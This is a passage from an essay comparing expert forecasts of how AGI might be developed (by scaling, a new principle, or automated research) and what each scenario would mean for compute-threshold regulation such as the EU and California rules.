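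Newport (2026), a computer scientist who writes popular books about technology, rejects the whole forecast in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He thinks AI is "many, many key technical innovations away" from superintelligence, if superintelligence is possible at all. In his view, the companies avoid explaining how they would get there by saying that their models will work it out, a claim futurists have made since the 1960s. It is fair to ask for a mechanism, but the claim's age is a poor argument against it, since people kept making promises about neural networks for decades before they worked.

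The companies that make this forecast sell the systems that would do the research, but some people who repeat it work on AI safety and would much prefer it to be false.

### Kapoor and colleagues on what sets the pace

The forecasts so far are about who will have an idea, but how quickly it affects the world is a separate question. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to spread after their invention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, if AI discovered new drugs much faster, they would still need years of clinical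 trials, so the useful question would be how to speed up the trials safely.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but think most tests of it use tasks whose answers are easy to check. They see a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones, and cite the experiment in which expert reviewers rejected two papers by AI agents. Kapoor helped run that experiment, and the essay announces a new non-profit, STABL, that will study the obstacles they describe. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and the results could prove them wrong.

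Byrnes disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about almost everything after the invention. He points out that a person can learn to operate a new kind of robot with a few hours of practice, without anyone redesigning the human brain. He argues that a true AGI would do the same, so the slow work of fitting AI into each industry would largely disappear. The evidence so far supports Kapoor and colleagues, because companies have had to adapt their AI systems to each new use. But Byrnes is describing a kind of system that doesn't exist yet, and we can't learn much about it from past language models.

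### Where the forecasts divide

Most of the disagreement comes down to three questions.

| Forecast | Do current methods lack something essential? | Could people find it with little compute? | Could AI find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and refinement | Probably not | Small refinements only | Yes, as a growing share of the work |
| A new principle | Yes | To a first demonstration, according to Sutskever | Not the main hope |
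| Byrnes | Yes | Yes, and run it with little too | As a research tool |
| Automated research | Possibly | Less important, since AI would do the searching | Yes |

People need far less data than language models do, which proves that a better way to learn exists but not that AGI requires it. A system that learns inefficiently may still learn enough if somebody pays for the data and chips. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence that language models can go beyond what people already know, at least where a computer can check the answer. There is less evidence of this for problems that nobody has stated precisely, and sceptics now limit their claim to those problems, with some justification.

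If the past is any guide, the answer to the second question is encouraging for small groups, though it depends on the idea. A small group could have afforded the transformer's reported experiments but not Chinchilla's. Sutskever's claim is about proving an idea, and history supports it fairly well. Byrnes also claims that the finished system would need little compute, but no idea behind today's leading systems has worked out that way. Each of the nine ideas since 2013 in the case histories needed a company to adopt it at scale.

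AI might find the missing idea itself, but models have so far done much better at answering precise questions, such as Erdős's, than at choosing and pursuing their own. Newer models have already replaced most of those tested, so these results reflect what AI could do in early 2026 and may not hold in 2028.

### Consequences for oversight based on compute

Governments have used training compute to decide which AI systems need special attention, because large data centres are expensive, rare and hard to hide. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10²⁶.

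These rules wouldn't cover the system Byrnes expects. His figure of roughly 2.5 × 10²¹ operations is 1/4,000 of the European threshold, and even the reader's higher estimate for a human lifetime is about 1/33 of it. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known. Knowing where the large data centres are and what they are running would then be "only marginally helpful". He doesn't think governments could realistically police people who experiment with toy models and post the results online. One LessWrong reader concluded that if Byrnes is right, most current work on AI governance would fail, and researchers would have to learn how to make AGI safe before anyone invents it.

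A less dramatic idea would cause less trouble for rules based on compute. The transformer took little compute to demonstrate, but a very capable transformer takes a great deal, so the rules would still apply before it became dangerous. They would fail completely only if a small computer were enough both to find the idea and to use it.

Compute thresholds can also weaken gradually. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, a rate within the range given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.2 × 10²³ in 2028. Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that small developers benefit less, because the biggest gains have come at large scale. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep up, but would then have to watch many more developers.

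Byrnes also worries about campaigns against large language models. Researchers who want to replace those models can present themselves as allies of people who fear AI, although he considers their work the most dangerous of all. A rule that made large training runs harder might push talent and money towards those researchers.

Kapoor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about oversight for a different reason. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on restricting AI to a few groups or on making every model behave well. They would put more effort into resilience, preparing society to withstand misuse and accidents. Such defences would help whether the next idea came from Google, a university or someone working alone. But they take years to build, and Byrnes doubts there would be any warning.
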